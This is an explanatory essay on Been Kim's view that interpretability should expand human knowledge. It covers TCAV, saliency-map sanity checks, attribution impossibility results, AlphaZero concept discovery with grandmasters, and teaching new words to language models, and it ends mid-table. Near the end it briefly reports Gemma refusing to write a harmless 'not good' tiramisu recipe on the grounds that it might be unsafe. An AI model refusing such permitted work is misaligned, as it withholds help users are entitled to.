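# Been Kim's view that interpretability should expand human knowledge

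## What does Kim mean by learning from machines, and how did she come to this view?

Interpretability is research into what AI models represent and why they produce the outputs they do. Researchers mostly want to find faults in a model or check that it is safe to use. Been Kim thinks interpretability should also expand human knowledge. In her view, people should be able to study a machine that has become very good at something and learn things that no person yet knows, perhaps in board games first and later in medicine and science.

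Kim studied mechanical engineering at Seoul National University, earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT and joined Google Brain, now part of Google DeepMind. Her best-known method, TCAV, won UNESCO's Netexplo award, and in 2022 she gave a keynote at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to The Gradient, a podcast that interviewed her.

### What humans and machines can represent

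Kim explains the idea with two overlapping circles. H contains everything humans can represent, meaning they have a concept for it that they can use to think and talk. M contains everything a machine can represent. Kim (2023), in *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a lecture to Stanford students that March, put the thought that a dog is fluffy in H because everyone in the room shared the vocabulary for it. Conversation between people and machines depends on the overlap. The region M−H contains whatever a machine represents and humans do not. Kim wants people to learn from that region, which would move part of it into H.

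Kim's analogy is the Korean word *jeong*. In *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), a workshop talk that December, she explained that it names a feeling between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. Kim said she would have to tell a listener a lot about Korean culture before they truly understood the word, and by then they would have learned something new. Two people can do this because they already have so much in common, such as having families and wanting to survive. Humans and machines lack even that, so Kim expects M−H to be huge. She also expects both the useful and the unwelcome surprises from machines to come from it.

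Kim does not hope to learn all of M. When a member of the workshop audience asked whether important safety concepts might stay outside even an enlarged H, she answered that M and H will never coincide, just as two Koreans in a room don't agree on everything. She added that parts of M may be impossible for humans to grasp, so researchers will have to choose what to learn. This makes her claim more modest than the diagram suggests, and also harder to refute, because a concept that people fail to learn may be one they cannot grasp.

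### Move 37

Kim's standard example of something in M−H comes from Go. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, then one of the top professionals, and won four. According to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game surprised the commentators, who almost unanimously said that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose it. Lee took more than twelve minutes to reply and lost the game. Kim watched all five games, and she told the Stanford students that the move had turned the second one around. Google DeepMind also calls the move pivotal and says it "upended centuries of traditional wisdom".

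Kim makes a fairly narrow claim about human understanding of the move. In the December talk, Kim allowed that people can perhaps explain it in retrospect, "in pages of details", but said that "we don't quite understand how to generalize this move". By this standard, a player who understands the concept could tell whether a new position calls for the same kind of play.

Stronger programs have since made move 37 look less alien. In the LessWrong thread *what was so great about move 37*, the main developer of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, says that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before it searches ahead. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo makes one other exchange first and then plays the same move. But the developer adds that other moves were about equally good, that Lee's reply was fine, and that KataGo's evaluation barely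 shifts at that point. So Kim's remark that move 37 turned the game around is probably wrong.

The developer's view is closer to Kim's on whether anyone can generalise it. The developer thinks the possible continuations are simple, but that it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, and doubts that anyone could put that judgement into words in a practical way. Today's professionals may well have a better feel for such moves, but they would have got it from years of practice with programs and the feedback those programs give. If so, some of M−H has already passed into H without any interpretability research. The developer also sees no sharp border between human and machine play, because a top professional finds moves that strong amateurs would never consider, and the programs are further along the same scale. Where M−H begins therefore depends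 on which humans are being compared with the machine.

Go players have learned individual moves from AlphaGo. In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) described one of them, an early invasion of the corner. Players had long thought the textbook version unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the usual exchanges and gave away less influence, and within about a year of the match at least one professional had tried its version in an official game.

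People disagree about how much all this has improved human play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that superhuman Go programs can improve human decisions, but TuesdayBornWhale, writing as a competitive player in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), reads the same data as showing a minimal effect. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) that professionals now study with AI for hours a day. Its report covered a July 2026 match between KataGo and the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo. Shin Jin-seo practises with AI for more than ten hours a day and had a two-stone head start, yet a move in the opening of the first game made his preparation so useless that he thought of asking to start again. He lost that game and won the next two, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026).

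### TCAV: asking a machine about human concepts

Kim's best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), does not reach into M−H, because it translates a model's internal state only into concepts that people have. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) introduced the method. The paper already described one space for a model's internal state and another for human concepts, and it defined an interpretation as a function from the first to the second.

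Suppose an image classifier recognises zebras and an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to it. TCAV works like this:

1. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (thirty pictures per concept were enough in one of the paper's tests) and a second set of random pictures.
2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer, meaning the numbers that the layer's units produce. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per unit.
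3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. Its boundary is flat, and the direction at right angles to it, towards the striped side, is the concept vector $v$.
4. For each zebra picture $x$ she computes how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a tiny distance along $v$. This is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

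where $f(x)$ stands for the picture's activations at that layer and $h$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a zebra score.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. If a nudge towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 pictures, the TCAV score is 0.9. The score uses only the sign of the derivative, so 0.9 does not mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision, or even that their effect is large. Kim described the score more loosely in a January 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, as a measure of how much the probability of a prediction goes up.

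Any set of pictures yields some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

Their results show that they wanted the method for checking models. TCAV confirmed that stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, and it also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to a network's "apron" class. They also tested a model that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a scale from 0 to 4. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to aneurysms that doctors associate with a more serious grade. The model often graded mild cases too high, and the doctor who advised the team said she would like to tell it to give those aneurysms less weight. The doctor's knowledge was the standard for judging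 the model, which was reasonable given the model's mistakes.

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody already has. To test for stripes, an analyst must first think of stripes and find examples of them, and nobody knows which pictures to collect for a concept in M−H. Kim did not treat this as much of a drawback in 2019. She told Quanta Magazine that her team was writing up a version that discovers concepts automatically, but that medical experts tended to want to test their own hypotheses rather than get a list of concepts from the machine.

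### From revealing flaws to learning something new

The same interview is the best record of what Kim then thought interpretability was for. She divided the field into two branches. In interpretability for science, researchers study a neural network to work out its details. In interpretability for responsible AI, people only need to understand a system well enough to use it safely, as someone can use a chainsaw by reading the manual without knowing how the engine works. She said she had mostly worked on the second, where people could gain the understanding they needed by confirming that the system reflected useful human knowledge. She answered "Yes, exactly" when the interviewer asked whether the point was to reveal potential flaws in an AI's reasoning.

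The TCAV paper, which came out before the interview, does suggest that concept attribution "may help humans improve their own abilities" when a network has superhuman performance. But this is the last of a few suggestions for future work, and nothing else in the paper pursues it. The experiments all use concepts that the researchers chose, so the line is not good evidence that Kim already had her later programme in mind.

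By 2022, learning from machines had become Kim's main goal. In the abstract of her ICLR keynote, *Beyond interpretability*, she argued that researchers need to study AI systems as scientific objects, roughly the branch of research she had placed herself outside three years earlier. The ultimate goal, she wrote, was a language that would let people "learn from and be inspired by AI". According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), this language should reflect the nature of the machines, as human languages reflect human nature, and should expand what people know. She did not expect it to resemble any human language, and she thought that different tasks, such as construction and writing, would need different languages. In the talk, she placed Move 37 in the machine-only region. She also presented TCAV, now as a tool that could help people expand their knowledge, and gave early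 work on the chess program AlphaZero as an example.

Later that year, in *Been Kim*, an essay looking ahead to 2023, Kim called AI models "aliens" and complained that researchers built explanation tools by trial and error, with too little scientific basis. She gave an example of how a tool can mislead someone who assumes that machines see as people do. Researchers at the University of Tübingen had found that image networks rely more on texture than on shape. If an explanation highlights an elephant's outline, a person will naturally conclude that the network recognised the shape, but it may have responded to the texture of the skin.

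In a Stanford lecture in March 2023, Kim compared AI to a colleague who is very good at something, has strange values and may not care about surviving. She said her dream was to learn something new by talking with it. She warned the students that they would still not know by the end of the hour how AlphaGo had found move 37, and that the first part of the talk would be about moving backwards. At the December workshop, she applied the idea of learning from machines to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. She said that a better way to do interpretability is for people to extend themselves, and that this "might be the only way".

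### What the failure of saliency maps contributed

Kim traces the change to problems with feature attribution, a family of methods that score how much each input feature, such as a pixel, mattered to a prediction. She and others had worked on these methods for years. An early sign of trouble appeared in the TCAV paper, in a test of saliency maps, which display the scores as a picture. Kim and colleagues showed the maps to 50 people and asked whether a network had relied more on an image or on the caption written across it. Participants answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and those who got it wrong were about as confident as those who got it right.

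In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), including Kim, then ran a more basic test. They took a trained image network and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A randomised network predicts nothing useful, so an explanation of the original predictions should change. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in any picture and needs no trained network. Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed. Integrated Gradients, a popular method, gave a mixed result. A bird's outline stayed visible after much of the network was randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative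 scores broke down almost immediately.

When Kim retells this result, she leaves out the differences between methods. At the workshop she described explanations from trained and randomised networks as "virtually indistinguishable", which is true for some methods, but for others the explanations only look the same. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) gives evidence that the outcome also depends on the task, which weakens the finding further. When each image contains two objects and only one decides the label, a trained network's maps highlight that object and look clearly different from a random network's. Guided Backpropagation also passes the sanity check on such tasks.

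The theoretical result is harder to get around. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), which Kim also co-wrote, examines methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over some baseline inputs. It is linear (Kim says "additive" in her talks) if, in a model that just sums separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get on its own. Both properties sound desirable, and two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have them.

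Now suppose that a bank's model has turned down a loan and the applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. She sees only the attribution score for income and has to decide between "the output rises with income near my case" and "it falls". Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test and prove that, for any rule she might use,

$$\text{true positive rate} \le 1 - \text{true negative rate}.$$

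Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both rates, which already reaches the limit. The proof works by building counterexamples. Completeness ties the scores to the model's behaviour on baseline inputs, which may be very different from the applicant. One can therefore take two models, one whose output rises with income near her and one whose output falls, and adjust both far away from her so that income gets the same score in each, which makes it impossible to tell from the score which model she faces.

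This is a worst-case result. The two rates are the lowest that the rule achieves over all models of each kind, in a class rich enough to include such counterexamples, as the class of ordinary neural networks is. SHAP therefore isn't guaranteed to work, but it may still work well on a particular model. When someone at Stanford asked whether most papers using these values were invalid, Kim suggested that, optimistically, half of them might have hit the right answer, but the theorem can't support a figure like that. The experiments do suggest that the problem is common in practice. On real datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, both on questions like the applicant's and at finding features that a model ignores. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did better on images. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked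 proof of a related limit. When input features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The dates fit Kim's account only loosely. The sanity checks appeared in October 2018, and three months later she was still telling Quanta that the point of interpretability was to reveal flaws. The theorem appeared in December 2022, after she had already called learning from AI the ultimate goal in her keynote. Her Stanford slides, *Chasing my dreams to communicate with machines* (2023), show that between the sanity checks and the theorem she worked on follow-up papers that tested whether explanations help people notice errors planted in a model, with discouraging results. Her disappointment probably built up over several years, and the theorem confirmed it. The work on AlphaZero, which was under way by the time of the keynote, must have also moved her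 toward learning from machines by giving her a superhuman system to learn from.

In the December talk, Kim explained the failure by saying that researchers "pretended M is H because we didn't have anything better". People can see pixels, so they assumed they could use scores on pixels to understand how a machine reached its decision. A rival explanation is that nobody had specified what question a saliency map should be used to answer, so for years nobody noticed that it couldn't be used to answer any question reliably. Kim partly accepts this. She said in the same talk that a clear, measurable goal would have prevented the failure, and that saliency maps can still be useful for generating hypotheses when little is at stake.

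The theorem supports the rival explanation, since both the question of whether more income would help an applicant and its answer lie within H. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model many times with slightly different inputs, which requires no new concepts. The texture finding is better evidence for Kim's diagnosis, because the human way of seeing was the obstacle there, but people already had the concept of texture. Neither result shows that a machine has useful knowledge that humans lack, or that humans could learn it. For evidence of both, Kim turned to chess, where players have ratings and a quiz can show whether a grandmaster has learned something.

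## Have people learned anything new from a machine this way?

Kim's work on chess began in the overlap between H and M. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games, so its network might have contained nothing that a chess player would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including Kim and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tested whether the network represented human chess concepts. The question mattered, they wrote in the first version of the paper (November 2021), because if strong networks represent nothing like human concepts, people will struggle to understand any faithful explanation of what the networks do.

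The team began with concepts that programmers had already written as functions of the board position. Some, such as king safety and each side's threats, came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. The team wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a probe, essentially a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, to predict the function's value, and tested it on 30,000 positions from human games. They did this at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training.

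The probes predicted many of the concepts with high accuracy. They usually did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute this information. Most of it appeared after about 32,000 of the million training steps. AlphaZero first learned roughly what each piece is worth, and later learned about king safety and mobility. It started by trying every opening move about equally and then narrowed its choice, whereas early human players overwhelmingly opened with the king's pawn and later broadened theirs.

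Like TCAV, a probe can only find concepts that people already have, because it needs a function that already computes the right answer. There were hints of other concepts in the later layers, where the probes stopped improving or got worse. When McGrath and colleagues split the activations into factors without using labels, they could not explain most of the factors in those layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern in another network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, and its deeper layers with only 50–65%.

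Unexplained activity isn't necessarily knowledge, though. According to the preprint of the same paper, that network's rating drops from 2750 to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position. Some of the activity in its deep layers may reflect patterns that only work in familiar positions. To show that a network has useful knowledge that people lack, someone has to extract that knowledge and teach it to people.

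### Searching for a concept that nobody has named

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, with Kim as the last author, tried to do this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They chose chess because centuries of recorded play give a fairly good estimate of H, ratings measure skill, and engines have long been better than people. They also expected champions to pick up a new idea from examples alone, so the researchers didn't have to invent a language for it first.

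Their method uses AlphaZero's search. Before it moves, AlphaZero tries out sequences of moves and replies, evaluates the resulting positions with its network and spends more time on the promising lines. This leaves one line that it prefers and many that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assume that a clear preference has a reason, and that the reason corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those after $t$ moves of a rejected line. They then look for the vector $v$ that solves

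$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present at every step of the preferred line as in the rejected one. If the plan is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero, so that $v$ contains little beyond what is needed to satisfy the constraints. A vector of zeros also satisfies the inequalities, so in practice the search has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a margin. Schut and colleagues add further constraints from rejected lines that branch off later, and they ignore pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between those may be arbitrary.

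In TCAV, an analyst collects the examples that do and don't show a concept. Here AlphaZero's search supplies both, so nobody has to think of the concept beforehand. To focus on concepts AlphaZero learned late, Schut and colleagues took two versions of it 75 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger side scores about 61%, and kept positions where the two disagreed on the best move.

This produces a large number of vectors, many of which represent familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore applied two filters.

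They first tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector they found prototypes, which are positions where the same inequalities hold. As the student, they used the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some prototypes and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts, which they attribute to the 20% requirement. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, the remaining students reached a level that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

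The novelty filter then compared AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions along which the activations vary, $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's games and $u_i^h$ for human games. They measured how well $k$ directions from each set can rebuild the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty}(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2 .$$

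A positive score means the human games do worse. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed a further 27.1%. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter is weaker evidence for M−H than the formula may suggest. It counts only what shows up in grandmasters' games as H, but players also know ideas they rarely get to use. The vectors also come from positions in AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's directions. A concept that passes the filter is probably rare in human play, but some grandmaster may still know it.

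### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each got three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and no two got the same ones. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied them alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described a concept to them.

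In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural move towards the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black attacks the bishop with a pawn (9...h6) and it retreats to e3, so the detour's only effect is to draw Black's pawn forward. Four moves after the detour began, White lets Black take the queen, worth 9 points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White wins nothing back immediately and continues developing. The pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed enough for White to stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

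Another puzzle for this concept features a quiet queen move that prepares to give up the pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas. Over the whole concept, the same player went from 0 of 4 puzzles before the lesson to 2 of 4 after it. All four players solved more puzzles after the lesson:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
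| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | 1 |

In the last row, Schut and colleagues print 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain they report fits 7 of 16, as does the 44% in their 2023 preprint. Either way, the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

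Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The average is right (11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts), but the standard error looks too small. If scores rose for eight concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two, and the changes add up to 11, the ordinary standard error across concepts is at least 0.32. At 0.32 the gain would still be significant, though much less clearly. A cruder test that counts only the eight rises and two falls gives a p-value of about 0.11. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one, which seems the right reading.

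The player with the lowest starting score gained the most and the player with the highest gained the least, which often happens by luck alone. But this kind of luck would not raise the average, because the researchers assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random. The grandmasters probably did get better at something, but it is less clear what.

### What they got better at

An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero is much stronger at chess than any person, but AlphaZero isn't infallible, and the preprint records one grandmaster disputing its move. The preprint also gives a stricter scoring rule, under which players got no credit for finding the right move for the wrong reason, so lucky guesses are less of a worry. The study measured agreement with AlphaZero on selected puzzles, not whether the players went on to win more games.

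The more serious problem is the lack of a human control group. The student networks had a control group trained on random AlphaZero positions, but the paper describes nothing similar for the grandmasters. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may simply learn to distrust the obvious move and look for something quiet and strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and reply that top players look for such moves anyway. This is plausible, but the grandmaster in the example still chose the natural bishop move in the first puzzle and missed AlphaZero's idea in both.

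Results from the student networks are another reason for doubt. Networks trained on one concept's puzzles improved more on random positions than networks trained on random positions did, so the selected puzzles seem to have been good chess lessons in general. The same may be true for people. The final test used only the concepts each grandmaster had just studied, so it could not show whether they had learned those concepts or improved at chess generally. Adding puzzles for a concept the player had not studied would have helped, as would giving another group equally hard AlphaZero puzzles with no concept in common. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used a similar design with learners of basic chess tactics, who got recommended moves with no explanation, an empty one or a useful one.

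Such a control matters for Kim because the study used interpretability, in the form of concept vectors, to choose which puzzles the grandmasters saw. The players then learned as chess students always have, by looking at a strong player's solutions and working out the idea themselves. If hard AlphaZero puzzles chosen some other way taught them as much, the work on AlphaZero's internals would have added little. *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which calls the work of Schut and colleagues pioneering, chooses puzzles another way, using records of how people learn from them.

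Whether the concepts were new is also debatable. Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge as superhuman knowledge, and they say that the discovered concepts often combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The grandmaster explained the queen move in ordinary chess terms, as a way to stop a knight, protect a pawn and help a later pawn advance. Schut and colleagues say it is "not immediately clear" what the two example puzzles have in common. They argue that any description in words will make a concept sound like older ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. They may be right, but then the test scores are the main evidence that the players learned one concept rather than several useful tricks.

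The study comes closer than earlier work to Kim's standard for understanding Move 37, because the grandmasters had to apply an idea in positions they had not seen. Their results make it plausible that experts can learn from a network's internal concepts, but don't yet show that finding those concepts is what helped.

### Go players improved without it

Go offers far more data on whether people can learn from a superhuman program. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals, taken from the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021. They used the Go program KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory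 in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Their novel moves improved the most, by an average of about 1.1 percentage points of winning chance, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary moves. Before AlphaGo, novel moves were about 0.6 points worse than ordinary ones, and afterwards this gap almost disappeared. These gains add up, since each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

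Professionals seem to have absorbed some of the reasoning behind the programs' moves, as well as memorising the moves themselves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often human moves match those of such a program, and suggests that people copy its solutions and keep them. Shin and colleagues show that copying doesn't fully explain the improvement in play. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, when nearly every game has reached a position that no one has seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line.

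These are historical data, and Shin and colleagues say only that AI "may have" caused the improvement. Two other studies, which Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) summarise in *Computers and chess masters*, strengthen the case that it did. One found that play stayed about the same until a free program came out in early 2017, then improved by about two percentage points in less than two years. The other compared Korean players in the army, who had no access to such programs, with players who did. Only the players with access improved significantly.

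This supports Kim's belief that people can learn from machines that surpass them. But Go players learned through ordinary practice with the programs, so the grandmaster study would need to show that its method teaches faster than practice, or teaches things that practice does not.

Chess leaves more room for such a method. Bilalić and colleagues examined over 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players from 1985 to 2021 and found that the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had not significantly improved the best players. Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero in 2019 and began to sacrifice material for long-term advantages, but his moves in 2018 and 2019, though among his best, were not as good as at his peak in the early 2010s. The simplest explanation is that chess players had already trained with superhuman engines for more than a decade, so they had less to gain than Go players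 did in 2017. Alternatively, ordinary practice with an engine may fail to convey much of what a network like AlphaZero has learned, in which case Kim's approach could help. Eleven extra puzzles are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

Other researchers could test this further by giving the puzzles, which Schut and colleagues have published, to new players and adding a control group. Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code or the games they used because these are proprietary, and they withhold the players' individual answers for privacy. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends their approach to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and includes code for finding and analysing concepts. Schut and colleagues did not try their method outside chess, where there may be no rating to measure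 progress and no search tree to supply the examples.

Schut and colleagues would like learners to be able to ask questions. A grandmaster who preferred another move could play it against AlphaZero and see what was wrong with it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes, in discussing the Go results, that models can now explain their moves in English, which may speed up learning. Schut and colleagues suspect that people who are not world-class players would need more than examples, and that other fields may need new language for what machines know.

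## Can new words carry concepts between people and language models?

In her 2022 keynote, Kim called for a language for talking with AI but didn't say how to build one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that researchers coin new words, or neologisms, for talking with language models. Some would stand for human concepts that people want a model to follow, and others for machine concepts that people want to learn.

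### The argument for new words

The proposal starts from the premise that what humans know (H) and what models know (M) differ, even where they seem to overlap. For example, a model's notion of high-quality code is probably not quite the same as a programmer's. If so, understanding a model and controlling it are both problems of communication. When people have trouble communicating with each other, they often coin a word. Chess players talk about forks and pins because describing the pattern every time would take too long.

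A successful word also has a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and a word as general as "thing" conveys little. Hewitt and colleagues think the same holds for accounts of a neural network. A complete record of the network's calculations is exact but doesn't help anyone understand it, while saying that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position is too vague to help anyone decide when to trust AlphaZero. Words also combine with other words, so a user who had a word for a model's concept of a good answer could ask for a short answer that is good in that sense.

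Hewitt and colleagues' last argument is about people's habit of seeing human concepts in machines. In 2017 OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". People may assume from the name that the unit represents what they mean by sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M to remind readers that the machine's version probably differs in ways nobody has found yet. This seems sensible, but researchers can add the subscript without teaching the model anything.

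People can describe new things with the words they already have, which is an obvious objection to coining new ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a description may exist for any concept, but they expect some descriptions to be long and cumbersome. They also point out that people can build on a word like "house" to make "houseboat" and "courthouse", but can't build on a paragraph in the same way. This reply defends new words as a convenience, perhaps a very large one, but it doesn't show that people are unable to understand AI without them, which is the claim in the paper's title.

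### Teaching a model a word

Before a language model does anything else with a prompt, it turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method, neologism embedding learning, adds one entry to the model's list:

1. Researchers add a word $w$ to the vocabulary and give it an embedding $E_w$, usually copied from an existing word.
2. They write prompts $x$ that contain $w$. They pair each prompt with a chosen response $y_c$, which shows the concept, and a rejected response $y_r$, which does not.
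3. They adjust $E_w$ to favour the chosen responses, and leave every other number in the model as it was.

The third step solves

$$\min_{E_w} \; \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y_c, y_r)\big],$$

where $D$ is the set of examples and $\mathbb{E}_D$ the average over it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to prefer $y_c$ over $y_r$ more strongly than it did originally. In early experiments the model met this goal by making both responses less probable, and its text degenerated. Hewitt and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards raising the probability of $y_c$ itself.

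The model answers any prompt without $w$ exactly as it did before. The researchers also block it from writing $w$, so for now only people use the new word. They expect to later teach models when to use such words.

Training works the same way whether people are teaching a model a human concept or learning a machine concept from it, but the examples differ. People teach a concept by choosing responses that show something they already understand. When they want to learn one, they collect pairs that differ in some way the machine responds to but they don't yet understand, and then use $w$ in prompts to find out what it means.

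The researchers tested this on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. In two of the three tests, they tried to teach it human concepts. In the first, they replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600-1000 words". Gemma never met the length limits with the ordinary word, but met them much more often with the new one. The request still gave the limits in plain English, though, so the new word probably made Gemma obey an instruction rather than giving it a concept it lacked.

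The second word stood for variety. Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds it within 10 tries 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always picked 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance even with 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied. The test compared the new word only with Gemma's ordinary behaviour, so it can't show whether asking for varied guesses in plain English would have worked as well.

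The researchers tried to learn something from the model only in the third test. Gemma answered each of 50 questions seven times and rated its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word on its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. Gemma rated its answers 3.8 on average when asked for an "extremely good" answer, with the new word in place of "good", and 3.2 when asked for an "extremely not good" one. It wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, but refused to give one that was not good, saying the recipe might be unsafe. Refusals were often among the answers it rated lowest.

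The gap of 0.6 is hard to interpret without the average for ordinary answers. Gemma strongly tended to give a 4, so the new word may have done little to raise its ratings, and the negation may have lowered them by causing refusals. The researchers learned that Gemma gives refusals low ratings, but they could have seen this in the ratings they used for training.

### Asking the model what the word means

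A follow-up paper lets people learn more directly from a new word, by asking the model to explain it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (published at ICLR 2026), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a newer small model. A stronger model wrote the chosen responses by following English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible," but Gemma received only the new word and the responses.

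The researchers then asked Gemma for synonyms of each word and gave it a twelve-question questionnaire about the word's meaning. They call the answers self-verbalizations. Because a model can easily make up an explanation, they tested the answers by replacing the new word in the prompt with the explanation and measuring whether Gemma's behaviour changed in the same way. They call this test plug-in evaluation. The scores below show the percentage of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training responses that each method closed. A score above 100% means Gemma went further than the training responses did.

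| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
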